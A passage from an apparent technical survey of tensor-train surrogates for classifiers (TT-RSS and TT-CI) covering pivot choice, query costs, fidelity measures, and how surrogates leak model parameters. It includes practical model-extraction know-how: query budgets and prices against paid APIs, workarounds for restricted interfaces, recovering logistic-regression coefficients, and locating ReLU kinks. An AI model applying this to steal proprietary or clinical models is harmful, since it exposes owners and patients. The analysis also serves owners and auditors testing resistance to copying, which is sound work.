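With one pivot, this is the calculation that gave 1.36, a column entry times a row entry divided by the pivot entry. A small pivot entry magnifies the error, so the choice of pivot matters. The usual rule is to maximise the volume of $\hat{A}$, the absolute value of its determinant. For a single pivot the determinant is just the entry, so in the toy table this means choosing (1, 1), with a score of 0.881. The reconstruction then gives 0.415 for (0, 0), where the true value is 0.269, an error of 0.15 compared with 0.48 from the worst pivot. *Cross approximation* guarantees that, with maximum-volume pivots, no entry is off by more than $r+1$ times the first singular value left out, which is 0.20 here.

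Finding the best set of pivots is NP-hard, so in practice people use a heuristic called MaxVol. *A tensor-train multidimensional inverse Laplace transform* (2026) describes a search that starts from random columns, picks the rows that give the largest volume, and then picks new columns based on those rows. With many variables, TT-CI sweeps along the chain and improves the pivots at each link. Newer versions, such as the one in *Learning tensor networks with tensor cross interpolation* (Núñez Fernández, Ritter and colleagues, 2025), also determine the rank as they run.

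In principle this takes far fewer queries. *Black box cross approximation for multidimensional arrays* shows that about $n\,d\,r^2$ entries determine a tensor train of rank $r$ exactly. For $n = 22$ cores, $d = 2$ and $r = 2$, that is roughly 200 entries. But this result holds only if the function has exactly rank 2, and a classifier's score generally does not. The search also uses queries on pivots it later discards.

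The search also has to choose new queries based on the model's earlier answers. *Who can compete with quantum computers?* (2026) classes cross interpolation as active learning, because the algorithm decides which data to request. TT-RSS queries, by contrast, depend only on the pivots and the chosen values, so an attacker can prepare them all in advance and send them as one batch.

Searching can also fail completely when a classifier's output is close to zero almost everywhere, with narrow peaks where the realistic inputs lie. A search that begins in the flat region may never find the peaks, which physicists call an ergodicity problem. *Low-rank quantics tensor train representations of Feynman diagrams for multiorbital electron-phonon models* (2024) describes one remedy for this, which is to start extra searches at random points, look for inputs where the surrogate is badly wrong, and add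 them as pivots. TT-RSS relies on its user to supply pivots from the right region. On a network that reads handwritten digits, the TT-CI surrogate disagreed with the original on 84% of test images and the TT-RSS surrogate on 21%. However, TT-CI came closer on the largest of three networks that recognise bars and stripes.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also timed the two methods on the same computer. TT-RSS had 35 pivots for the random tensor train and 100 for the networks:

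| Function | TT-RSS (seconds) | TT-CI, sweeps only (seconds) | TT-CI, including set-up (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tensor train, 100 variables | 4 | 38 | 473 |
| Digit network, 144 pixels | 24 | 212 | 737 |
| Bars-and-stripes network, 400 pixels | 87 | 155 | 4,350 |

TT-RSS was faster every time, even though the researchers gave TT-CI the rank in advance. Most of TT-CI's time went on set-up in one software package, so comparing the sweep times is fairer. The timings also come from models on a local machine, where each evaluation is almost free. For an outsider who pays for each query, TT-CI could well be cheaper, at least on functions where its search succeeds.

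### Which pivots, and how many

For smooth functions, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues found that uniformly random pivots are good enough. For machine-learning models, they recommend examples from the training data or from the same distribution. In the immunotherapy study, the pivots were random patients from each model's training set, 50 for a logistic regression and 80 for a neural network. In an earlier experiment with networks that classify voices by gender, they drew 100 pivots from about 200 recordings that the networks had not trained on.

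A tensor train often fits its pivots more closely than other inputs, and Pareja Monturiol and colleagues note that this could reveal sensitive information about the pivots. The final rank cut and least-squares fit reduce this risk by stopping the surrogate from matching the pivots exactly. Even so, using other people's records as pivots would protect the training patients better. This should be possible, since Pareja Monturiol and colleagues say that the conversion doesn't need the original patient data, but they did not try it in their experiments with clinical models.

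An outsider usually has no training records and needs substitute data. For a medical model, this could be a public cohort of similar patients. If no such data are available, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suggest Monte Carlo methods, which sample the input space at random, favouring inputs to which the model gives a high probability. These methods use up queries before construction of the surrogate begins.

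A bad choice of pivot does more harm when the model returns only labels. If a score of exactly 0.5 counts as negative, the toy model's table for the positive class contains only zeros and ones, with zeros where $x_2$ is off. It has rank one, so one pivot should be enough. The pivot (0, 1) recovers the table exactly, but (0, 0) fails because its entry is zero and the reconstruction would divide by it. TT-RSS avoids the problem by treating the class as another variable. TensorKrowch, the Python package in which its developers published the algorithm, assigns each pivot a class, either from labels that the user supplies or from the model's own output. The pivot (0, 0) then counts as an example of the negative class, where its entry is 1.

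Pareja Monturiol and colleagues converted one voice classifier to a tensor train 50 times at each of several settings. They began with 50 pivots, rank 5 and the embedding $[1, x]$, and changed one setting at a time. More pivots made the surrogates more accurate and the results more consistent. Raising the rank or adding powers of $x$ made the surrogates less accurate, even though both let the tensor train represent more functions. This is probably because each adds unknowns without adding pivots to determine them, and errors in the cores multiply along the chain of 500. If so, a larger surrogate helps only if the number of pivots also increases.

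With enough pivots, the method can recover a function from a tiny fraction of its table. In a test on random tensor trains with 100 two-valued variables and rank 10, it typically recovered the function to within rounding error from 35 pivots. That takes at most 245,000 queries, while the full table has about $10^{30}$ entries. With 20 pivots, some runs recovered the function exactly and others were far off.

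The clinical surrogates showed a milder version of this. A few classified patients little better than chance, which Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attribute to the randomness in TT-RSS. They had kept the pivot sets small because they were converting many models. An owner with only one model to convert can use more pivots, and can rerun the conversion if the result is poor.

The order of the variables also matters. Information passes along the chain through $r$ numbers at a time, so strong interactions between distant variables are harder to represent. TT-RSS puts the class variable in the middle to keep it reasonably close to every input. Images fit the format badly because neighbouring pixels can be far apart in the chain.

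### What the queries cost

For each variable, TT-RSS joins up to $N$ left parts, $d$ values and $N$ right parts, so the total is at most about

$$N^2\,d\,n$$

For 50 pivots and 22 cores with $d = 2$, this gives 110,000 queries. The neural networks in the immunotherapy study, with 80 pivots, needed up to 281,600, and the voice classifiers, with 100 pivots and 500 inputs, needed up to ten million. The query count grows in proportion to the number of variables, far more slowly than $d^n$, but with the square of the number of pivots.

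The real number is usually somewhat lower. The first and last variables have pivots on only one side, and one query to a model that returns scores gives the values for every class. Many left or right parts are also identical, especially when they contain only a few on-off inputs. SeeMPS, another Python library with a version of TT-RSS, merges these duplicates before it queries the model. But the formula assumes only $d$ values for each variable, the fewest that can fit the embedding. According to TensorKrowch's documentation, trying more values makes the surrogate more accurate but takes more computation. Five values per variable would raise the 110,000 to 275,000.

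SeeMPS's code for TT-RSS evaluates the model on every recombination of the samples, so someone who has only a log of 50 patients and their scores cannot run TT-RSS on it. The library's *Sketching constructions* misleadingly describes the algorithm as fitting the supplied samples with no further function evaluations.

For an outsider, the price and time required depend on the interface. At the Amazon rate of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 110,000 queries would cost $11 and ten million would cost $1,000. Tramèr and colleagues got about ten answers a second when they copied models on that service. At that speed, 110,000 queries would take three hours and ten million would take more than eleven days. A determined attacker could manage either, but a limit on queries would hinder the attack by restricting the number of pivots. With 22 cores, 10,000 queries are enough for 15 pivots, and 1,000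 are enough for only four.

Some interfaces would also reject many of the queries. If each cancer type has a separate on-off input, joining the left part of a lung cancer patient's inputs to the right part of a melanoma patient's can produce a patient with both cancers, and other combinations produce one with neither. A calculator that makes the user choose one type from a list cannot accept such patients. The attacker could avoid this by treating cancer type as a single variable with sixteen values. A form with six inputs would then need at most about 65,000 queries for 50 pivots.

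An attacker can use fewer queries by building the tensor train from a copy of the model. If the original is a logistic regression that returns precise scores, the attacker can solve for its coefficients first and then run all 110,000 evaluations on the copy. For other models, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suggest training a simple model on the available examples and converting that. They were addressing a shortage of data, but the same approach works when queries are limited. The resulting tensor train has the errors of the simple model as well as its own. An attacker who only wants a working copy also seems to have little reason to convert it to a tensor train.

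Hiding a model's scores does not prevent someone from building a surrogate. In the voice experiment, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used only the predicted class, to show that an ordinary user could do the same. They acknowledge that building a surrogate this way "can be considered a form of model-stealing attack". They propose the algorithm as a privacy tool for model owners, but outsiders can also use it to extract a model, and auditors can use it to test how well a model resists copying.

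An owner avoids the outsider's difficulties because the model runs on the owner's machine, accepts any combination of inputs and can process them in large batches. Converting the 400-pixel network with 100 pivots required up to eight million evaluations and took 87 seconds on a computer with a consumer graphics card. At ten queries a second, an outsider would need more than nine days to make eight million queries. With so many pivots, the singular value decompositions should in theory be the slowest step for the owner, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the number of pivots, but the measured times rose more slowly than that.

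The owner can also convert a finished model without retraining it, and can choose which outputs to build the surrogate from, such as full scores, scores rounded to a few levels, or labels alone. An outsider can use only what the interface returns.

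## Checking that the surrogate matches the original

TT-RSS always returns a tensor train, whether or not it resembles the original model, so the user has to check the result. To do this, the user sends both models inputs that weren't used to build the tensor train and compares the outputs. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used 1,000 such inputs in most of their tests and compared the outputs by two measures, which sometimes disagree badly.

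### Relative error and differing labels

The first measure is the relative error of the outputs. If $f$ is the list of the original's outputs on the test inputs and $\hat f$ is the surrogate's, the relative error is

$$R = \frac{\lVert f - \hat f \rVert}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. A perfect surrogate has an error of 0. One that outputs zero for every input has an error of 1. The second measure is the share of test inputs to which the two models give different labels.

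Suppose a model's outputs for one patient, before squaring, are 0.8 for responder and 0.6 for non-responder, giving probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. A surrogate with outputs of 4.0 and 3.0 has a relative error of 4 but gives the same probabilities, because both outputs are five times too large and the factor cancels when each square is divided by the sum of the squares. A surrogate with outputs of 0.6 and 0.7 has a relative error of only 0.22, yet it labels the patient a non-responder.

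The share of differing labels is therefore the better guide to how the surrogate will classify, but it does not cover the scores. A surrogate can match every label and still give probabilities that are much too extreme. Someone who needs the scores should compare the probabilities after the division, which removes harmless differences in scale.

Either measure applies only to the kind of input tested. Jagielski and colleagues point out that realistic inputs usually occupy a small part of the input space, which makes it much easier to match a model on them than on every possible input. If two models agree on all of 1,000 randomly drawn patients, they probably disagree on fewer than 0.3% of patients like those. They could still disagree often on patients with unusual combinations of measurements.

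### Mathematical test functions

The easiest test uses a function that is already a tensor train, such as the random rank-10 ones in the previous section, because a perfect surrogate then exists. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also tried Slater functions, $e^{-\lVert z\rVert}/\lVert z\rVert$, which come from physics. They used five continuous variables, wrote each as a string of binary digits, and capped the surrogates' rank at 10. The table gives the median relative error over ten runs. For the random tensor trains, the smaller pivot sets had 20 pivots and the larger sets had 35. For the Slater functions, they had 50 and 100.

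| Function | TT-RSS, smaller set | TT-RSS, larger set | TT-CI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tensor train, 100 variables | 0.36 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Random tensor train, 200 variables | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Slater function, 100 binary digits | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.63 |
| Slater function, 200 binary digits | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Slater function, 500 binary digits | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.68 |

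Errors around 10⁻¹⁴ come from computer rounding, so they count as exact recovery. With 20 pivots, the runs tended to end near either 10⁻¹⁴ or 0.1, so the researchers report medians. If six runs out of ten had an error of 10⁻¹⁴ and four had an error of 0.3, the mean would be 0.12, which is far from the error of every run.

The median can mislead too, because it can jump when one or two runs switch between success and failure. With 20 pivots, the function of 200 variables appears far easier than the function of 100, but this may only mean that more than half of the ten runs on the larger function happened to succeed. The median is also a poor guide to any single run, so someone who builds one surrogate still has to test it.

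The Slater functions are more like a real classifier, because no tensor train of the permitted rank matches them exactly. Using more pivots reduced the error, but it stayed well above zero.

An imperfect surrogate may still be accurate enough to answer a particular question. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also reconstructed the AKLT state, a quantum state of a chain of particles that has an exact tensor train of rank 2. Twelve pivots were enough to recover it exactly, even for 500 particles. With only six pivots the reconstruction was inexact, but it still gave the right value for the property that identifies the state's phase of matter.

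### Image classifiers

The image tests used neural networks with two hidden layers, of 500 and 200 neurons. Some of the networks told vertical bars from horizontal stripes in black-and-white pictures, with 100% accuracy. Another read MNIST digits, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, with 98% accuracy. All the surrogates had rank 10, and TT-RSS took its pivots from the training images. These are again medians over ten runs:

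| Network | Method | Relative error | Differing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars and stripes, 12 × 12 pixels | TT-RSS, 50 pivots | 0.60 | 0.9% |
| | TT-RSS, 100 pivots | 0.40 | 0.5% |
| | TT-CI | 0.41 | 2.1% |
| Bars and stripes, 16 × 16 pixels | TT-RSS, 50 pivots | 0.41 | 1.2% |
| | TT-RSS, 100 pivots | 0.45 | 5% |
| | TT-CI | 0.44 | 1.5% |
| Bars and stripes, 20 × 20 pixels | TT-RSS, 50 pivots | 0.51 | 13.7% |
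| | TT-RSS, 100 pivots | 0.51 | 15.1% |
| | TT-CI | 0.51 | 3.9% |
| MNIST digits, 12 × 12 pixels | TT-RSS, 50 pivots | 11.7 | 31.2% |
| | TT-RSS, 100 pivots | 5.51 | 20.7% |
| | TT-CI | 1.20 | 84.1% |

On the digits, the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. TT-CI has a much smaller relative error than TT-RSS, but its surrogate disagrees with the network about as often as random guessing among the ten digits would, which is about 90% of the time. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suspect that its outputs were near zero for all the test images, which would explain an error close to 1. The TT-RSS surrogate, despite its larger error, gives the same label as the network on about four images in five.

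For the largest bars-and-stripes network, all three surrogates have a relative error of 0.51, so this measure does not distinguish them, even though the share of differing labels ranges from 3.9% to 15.1%. The researchers suggest that TT-RSS may need more pivots or a higher rank. Rank is probably not the main limitation, because the TT-CI surrogate also had rank 10 and did much better. Increasing the number of pivots from 50 to 100 did not help either, so the choice of pivots may matter more than their number, at least in this range.

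### Voice classifiers and retraining

In the voice experiment, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues built their surrogates from labels alone, as an outsider might have to. Each network took 500 inputs describing the frequencies in a one-second recording. The 3,250 original networks averaged about 82% accuracy on 300 test recordings. The surrogates, with rank 5 and 100 pivots, typically reached 70–75%.

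These figures measure accuracy at the task, which does not determine fidelity. If an original with 82% accuracy and a surrogate with 75% accuracy choose between two classes, they could agree on anywhere from 57% of recordings, if they were never wrong about the same one, to 93%, if the surrogate repeated all the original's mistakes. This hardly matters for the image networks, because the originals are almost perfect, so a surrogate's accuracy is close to its rate of agreement with the original.

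The researchers then retrained the surrogates for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the roughly 200 recordings from which they had drawn the pivots. Accuracy rose to 78–80%. Retraining adjusts the cores to do the task better, without constraining them to stay close to the original network. A retrained surrogate with 80% accuracy could agree with the original on anything from 62% to 98% of recordings, so the higher accuracy does not show that the surrogate matches the original more closely.

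Pareja Monturiol and colleagues likewise write that, for the digits, gradient descent could bring a tensor train close to the original 98% accuracy, but the result would be a different model. Even training a copy in almost the same way does not reproduce the original. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original on only 93.4% of inputs, because training is partly random.

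An owner who only wants a good model to publish can retrain without worrying about this. An auditor who is using the surrogate to study the original should measure agreement before and after retraining, or fit the surrogate to the original's answers instead of the correct labels. The second option requires more queries but keeps fidelity as the goal.

### Signs of a bad surrogate

A much larger error on new inputs than at the pivots suggests that there are too few pivots, as do very different results from repeated runs. For the random tensor trains, the test error was often several orders of magnitude larger than the error at the pivots until the recovery became exact. For the Slater functions, adding pivots lowered the test error and slightly raised the error at the pivots, as one would expect if the surrogate was fitting the whole function more evenly.

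A surrogate can perform about as well on other inputs as on its pivots and still not match the original. The bars-and-stripes surrogates had similar errors on pivots and test images, although up to 15% of labels differed for the largest network. The voice surrogates were only slightly more accurate on their pivots than on other recordings.

If raising the rank lowers the accuracy, as in the voice experiments, the rank is too high for the number of pivots. Lowering the rank is easier for an outsider than adding pivots because it requires no new queries.

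Pivots from the wrong region can produce a surrogate whose outputs are near zero on realistic inputs, as apparently happened to TT-CI on the digits. The relative error is then near 1, and the labels are little better than guesses. It is best to check the outputs before converting them to probabilities, because squaring two tiny outputs and dividing by their sum can still give a probability of 0.9, which hides the problem.

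Adding pivots helps only up to a point when a function does not suit a one-dimensional chain. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues attribute much of the loss on the digits to this mismatch. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) gives an example in which the variables are connected in a ring, with rank $r$ at every link. Cutting a chain in two breaks one link, but cutting a ring in two breaks two, so up to $r^2$ numbers may have to pass between the ring's halves. A tensor train therefore generally needs a rank that grows as $r^2$ to represent the same function. A ring of rank 5 could need a chain of rank 25, with about 25 times as many numbers in each core.

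They also show that, for neural networks that work on graphs, the rank a chain needs can depend heavily on the order of the variables. This suggests testing other models by rebuilding the surrogate with the variables in a different order. If its agreement with the original changes a lot, the chain is probably causing some of the mismatch.

Finally, a run can fail for no visible reason, as happened with a few clinical surrogates that did little better than chance. These failures showed up as a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on responders and on non-responders) near 50%. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also report medians for the clinical surrogates, so that the rare failures do not lower the figure for a typical one.

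### Other work on tensor-network surrogates

The accuracy figures for TT-RSS above come from its developers. Other groups have recently tested tensor-network surrogates built by different methods, and their work helps show how good a surrogate has to be.

Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use surrogates to explain individual predictions. A Shapley value measures how much one input contributed to a prediction, by averaging the effect of adding it to each possible subset of the other inputs. The researchers prove that if the surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the original for every subset, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$. The error can double because each effect is the difference between two outputs, and both can be wrong by $\varepsilon$. The guarantee depends on the largest error, so a low average error or a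 high share of matching labels is not enough.

Heidari and Rabusseau later replaced the chain with a network shaped like the molecule whose properties the original model predicts. On small molecules, their surrogates gave Shapley values almost identical to the exact ones (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match in direction) from as few as 50 queries. They checked each surrogate by measuring how much of the variation in the original's outputs it explained on queries not used for fitting. Each surrogate covers a single molecule and only has to predict what happens when parts of it are masked, so the query count is not comparable with the 110,000 for a clinical surrogate.

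Heidari and colleagues report that richer embeddings make their surrogates more faithful, but adding powers of $x$ made the voice surrogates less accurate. The methods fit the cores differently, so a user of TT-RSS should test a richer embedding before relying on it.

*Learning quantum functions using tensor cross interpolation* (2026) adapts cross interpolation to functions of continuous inputs whose coefficients are not directly accessible. The adapted method evaluates the function on a grid, builds a tensor train of those values and converts that into a tensor train of the coefficients. The search could still miss narrow peaks like those of the digit network.

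In *Local tensor-train surrogates for quantum learning models*, Nair and Ferrie (2026) study surrogates that only have to match a model within a small region around one input. They divide the error into three parts, which come from approximating the model by a polynomial, limiting the rank, and using a finite number of samples. More queries reduce only the last part. If a surrogate stops improving as queries are added, the next things to try are a higher rank, a richer embedding or a smaller region.

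In the experiments on quantum models, errors were lower for smaller regions. An auditor might likewise get a closer match from a surrogate for one cancer type or a narrow age range than from one for all patients. However, the theoretical bounds are too loose to replace testing. In the worst case, they multiply the error from limiting the rank by about 1.51 for each input, or by roughly 5,700 in total for 21 inputs.

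## Which original parameters a tensor-train surrogate gives away

TT-RSS uses only the original model's answers. It builds the same surrogate from any two models that give the same answers, provided the pivots and random numbers are also the same. A surrogate can therefore reveal an original parameter only if the original model's function determines that parameter, and only as precisely as the surrogate reproduces that function.

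In the clinical study, for example, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues standardised each input before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A coefficient of 0.4 on an input with a standard deviation of 0.8 has the same effect as a coefficient of 0.6 on one with a standard deviation of 1.2, because both add 0.5 to the logit per raw unit. If the intercepts also match on the raw scale, the two models give every patient the same score. The surrogate can reveal the 0.5, but not the coefficient or the standard deviation separately.

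### Logistic regression

The scores of a logistic regression determine its coefficients, so a surrogate that reproduces the scores gives the coefficients away. The attacker evaluates the surrogate at pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and applies the logit equations, just as with the original model. If $f_1$ is the surrogate's output for responders before squaring and $f_0$ its output for non-responders, the logit is

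$$L(x) = 2\ln\left|\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\right|$$

An attacker who has the surrogate's file can run the evaluations freely. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues report that they can recover logistic regression coefficients from a tensor train in this way, and they use these coefficients in their attacks.

They also used the surrogate to explain predictions, which shows how much of the original model it retains. For each input, they averaged over the other inputs and measured how much the surrogate's score changed when that input rose by one unit. After they divided each set of values by its largest member, the surrogate's values matched the original coefficients almost perfectly. Because of that division, the comparison confirms only the relative sizes of the coefficients, but it still shows that the property that makes the surrogate interpretable also helps an attacker.

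### Why scrambling the cores does not hide a coefficient

The leak is easiest to see in a tensor train of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. The toy model, with coefficients 1 and 2 and intercept −1, has odds of $e^{x_1 + 2x_2 - 1}$. *Compressing multivariate functions with tree tensor networks* (2024) lists exponentials of this kind among the functions of rank one, because they split into one factor per variable. Each core then holds just two numbers:

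| Core | Entry for 0 | Entry for 1 | Ratio | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.000 | 2.718 | 2.718 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.368 | 2.718 | 7.389 | 2 |

The last column contains the coefficients. At rank one, a gauge transformation can only multiply one core by a number and divide another by the same number. Multiplying the first core by −5 and dividing the second by −5 gives entries of −5 and −13.59 in the first, and −0.074 and −0.544 in the second. This changes every entry but neither of the two ratios. The intercept is also unchanged, because it is the logarithm of the product of the two entries for 0. No gauge transformation can hide these parameters, however many inputs the model has. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues do not make this argument, but it follows from the formula for the logit.

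The clinical surrogates are less transparent, because they approximate the square roots of the scores and have rank 2. At higher ranks, a gauge transformation inserts an invertible matrix after one core and its inverse before the next, which mixes the entries within each core. The toy model's logit, which has rank 2, shows the effect. One gauge transformation changes its cores as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2x_2 - 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 + x_1 & 1 + x_1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2x_2 - 2 \\ 3 - 2x_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

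After scrambling, an attacker can no longer read the intercept or the relative size of the coefficients from a single core. But multiplying the cores still gives −1 at (0, 0), 0 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1), and subtracting the first value from the other two gives coefficients of 1 and 2. Scrambling therefore offers little protection, because the attacker can run the surrogate instead of inspecting it.

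### Where to evaluate the surrogate

If the surrogate's logit is within $\delta$ of the original's at both inputs of a pair, the recovered coefficient is off by at most

$$\frac{2\delta}{|x_j - x'_j|}$$

This favours inputs that are far apart, as it did with rounded scores. But a surrogate is usually accurate only near its pivots, so $\delta$ can grow quickly as the attacker chooses inputs farther from them.

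Take a logistic regression with one continuous input, a coefficient of 1 and an intercept of 0. With the embedding $[1, x]$, each of the surrogate's two outputs is a straight line in $x$. If these lines match the square roots of the true probabilities at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, an attacker can recover the coefficient exactly by dividing the change in the surrogate's logit between those points by the change in $x$. The same calculation between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$ gives 1.38. Near $x = 4.08$, the line for the negative class crosses zero and the surrogate's logit becomes infinite.

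An attacker is therefore safest staying within the range of real patients and choosing cases with scores near 0.5. Patients with pancreatic cancer would be a poor choice because all those in the largest training cohort were non-responders, and Pareja Monturiol and colleagues found that the surrogate's score for this cancer barely changed with any input. The attacker can also average results over many base patients, which reduces errors that vary between patients but not errors they all share.

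### How discretised scores blur the coefficients

Before building the clinical surrogates, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues divided the original model's scores into $b$ bins, then replaced each score below 0.5 with the lower limit of its bin and each score above 0.5 with the upper limit. With six equal bins, for example, scores of 0.27 and 0.73 become 0.167 and 0.833. The surrogate still returns continuous scores, because they discretised only the values used to build it.

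The table shows what happens to the toy model if a surrogate reproduces the binned scores perfectly. The bins are equally wide, and a score of exactly 0.5 counts as below 0.5.

| Bins $b$ | Score at (0, 0) | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (0, 1) | Recovered $w_1$ (true value 1) | Recovered $w_2$ (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | infinite |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
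| 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 2.09 |

The estimates of $w_2$ are too large because its two scores lie on opposite sides of 0.5 and binning pushes them apart. The two scores for $w_1$ both move down, so most of the error cancels. With more bins, the shifts are smaller and the coefficients are more accurate. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues also report that recovery becomes more accurate as $b$ increases, and that their cohort attack on the recovered coefficients improves. They note that binning pushes the surrogate's scores towards the extremes, which fits the overestimates in the table.

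A real surrogate would not return exactly 0 and 1 for $b = 2$, because the low rank and the least-squares fit smooth out the jump between them. An attacker could then compute finite coefficients, but could not infer the overall size of the original's coefficients from them, because labels alone do not determine it. Someone who knows how the developers trained the original could guess a plausible scale from that knowledge, but not from the surrogate.

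With more bins, an attacker might be able to correct for part of the distortion by training their own logistic regressions, converting them with the same settings, and comparing the recovered coefficients with the true ones.

Nobody has derived a bound on the error of the recovered coefficients. The formula with $\delta$ does not provide one, because $\delta$ is unknown. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues leave the problem to future work, since a bound would have to account for the binning, any restrictions on the queries and the surrogate's approximation error. An owner therefore cannot use a formula to choose a $b$ that guarantees a given uncertainty in each coefficient, but can instead run the recovery on their own surrogate and compare the results with the real coefficients.

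### Knowing that the original was a logistic regression

The recovery works only if the attacker knows, or correctly guesses, that the original was a logistic regression. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues concede that this "may be a strong assumption", but it is not strong for LORIS, whose formula is public, or for most clinical scores whose developers describe their method in a journal.

An attacker who does not know the model type can test the surrogate for signs of logistic regression, in which a given change to one input adds the same amount to the logit for every patient. Binning disturbs this pattern. With ten bins, switching on $x_1$ in the toy model adds 0.98 to the logit when $x_2$ is off but 0.81 when $x_2$ is on, although the true effect is 1 in both cases. The test could therefore reveal strong interactions between inputs, but it could not distinguish weak ones from the effects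 of binning.

The rank is another clue to the original model's type. The clinical surrogates have rank 2 for logistic regressions and rank 5 for neural networks, and the sizes of the published matrices reveal the rank even after randomisation. An owner could remove this clue by using the same rank for both.

If the guess is wrong, the equations still produce 22 numbers. For a surrogate of a neural network, these numbers describe roughly how the logit responds to each input near the chosen base patient, not the network's weights.

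### Why a network's weights do not survive

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues recover no neural-network weights from their surrogates and state that the weights cannot be recovered. They note that their method for recovering coefficients does not readily extend beyond logistic regression. They do not prove that all other methods would fail, but results on neural networks and the settings of the clinical surrogates give good reasons to expect them to.

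Reordering a ReLU network's neurons or rescaling their weights leaves its function unchanged. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that almost every architecture has a whole region of weight settings where these are the only changes that preserve the function. Some architectures also have regions where other changes preserve it, even though the network has no redundant neurons.

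For many networks, a perfect copy of the function would therefore determine the weights well enough to be useful. This is also true of networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU. *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks* (Grohs and Trödler, 2026) proves that, apart from some exceptional weight settings, exact outputs at almost any $2P+1$ inputs determine the weights of a network with $P$ parameters, up to the order and signs of the neurons. For a tanh network with 818 parameters, that is 1,637 exact outputs, far fewer than the 281,600 queries TT-RSS may use on a network of this size, but a surrogate's outputs are not exact.

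Small errors matter because networks with nearly the same function can have very different weights. Consider a network with one input and the logit

$$S = 100\max(0,\; x) - 100\max(0,\; x - 0.0001)$$

The logit is zero for negative $x$, climbs steeply to 0.01 and stays there. The score is therefore never more than 0.0025 away from that of a network whose weights are all zero. Telling the two apart would require a surrogate more accurate than that. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves more generally that a sequence of networks can have outputs that shrink towards zero everywhere while any weights that produce those outputs grow without limit. In logistic regression, by contrast, a small error in the logits causes only a proportionally small error in the coefficients.

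Binning makes the problem worse. Grohs and Trödler showed earlier that, under certain conditions, even the function computed by a tanh network with rounded outputs is hard to recover in the worst case. Halving the root-mean-square error takes at least about four times as many queries, until the number of queries reaches a threshold that can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

The neural network's surrogate is also too small to hold all the information. Some of the numbers in a tensor train are redundant because gauge transformations can change them without changing the tensor it represents. *High-dimensional extreme eigenvalue problems* (2026) gives the number of independent entries as the number stored minus the square of the rank at each link. A clinical surrogate for a logistic regression has 84 independent numbers out of 168, more than enough for the regression's 22 parameters.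 In the neural network's surrogate, only about 455 of the 1,020 numbers are independent, partly because the links near the ends of the chain cannot use the full rank of 5.

By contrast, the function of a ReLU network can vary in as many independent ways as the network has parameters, minus one for each hidden neuron, as Grillo and Montúfar prove. If the clinical networks use ReLU, that is 818 − 38 = 780 ways. A surrogate that varied smoothly with the weights would then leave at least 325 independent combinations of them undetermined. With tanh it would leave more undetermined, because all 818 parameters affect the function independently.

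What the surrogate loses includes the very features that attackers use to locate a ReLU network's weights. The function has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The example network from the first section had the logit

$$S = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + 3x_2)$$

With $x_2 = 1$, the logit falls by 2 per unit of $x_1$ between −3 and 0.5, then rises by 4 per unit. With $x_2 = 2$, the turning point moves to $x_1 = 1$. The turning point therefore follows the line $2x_1 = x_2$, which reveals that the first neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1.

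A surrogate with the embedding $[1, x]$ cannot have such a kink, because its outputs before squaring are linear in each input when the others are fixed. If a surrogate matched this logit directly at $x_1 = 0$ and $x_1 = 1$, its output would rise in a straight line from −6 to −5 and equal −5.5 at the kink, where the true value is −7. Squaring the outputs and converting them to probabilities would bend the line smoothly, but neither that nor adding $x^2$ to the embedding would restore the kink.

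This protection comes from the surrogate's settings, not from the tensor-train format. A tensor train that divides each input into a fine grid can follow a kink closely, and a higher rank and more bins would preserve more of the network's function. If the match became close enough, an attacker could query the surrogate in place of the network and try to recover the weights from its outputs. The surrogates that Pareja Monturiol and colleagues have built from networks with TT-RSS generally match the originals much less closely. The researchers accept that a surrogate may differ greatly from the network as long as it still does the task well.

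## How far neural-network weights can be recovered from queries

Someone who queries a network directly can find the kinks that a tensor-train surrogate smooths over. If the network uses ReLU, accepts any input and returns precise outputs, they can use these kinks to recover its weights one neuron at a time. Researchers have rebuilt small networks almost exactly this way, up to the order and scale of their neurons, but deeper networks are much harder to recover. A different method has recovered the output layer of large language models, but none of the earlier layers.

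### Finding a neuron from its kink

Between kinks, the logit of a ReLU network follows a straight line as an input moves. Take the small network from the first section, with the logit

$$S = 3\max(0,\; 2x_1 - x_2) - 2\max(0,\; x_1 + 3x_2)$$

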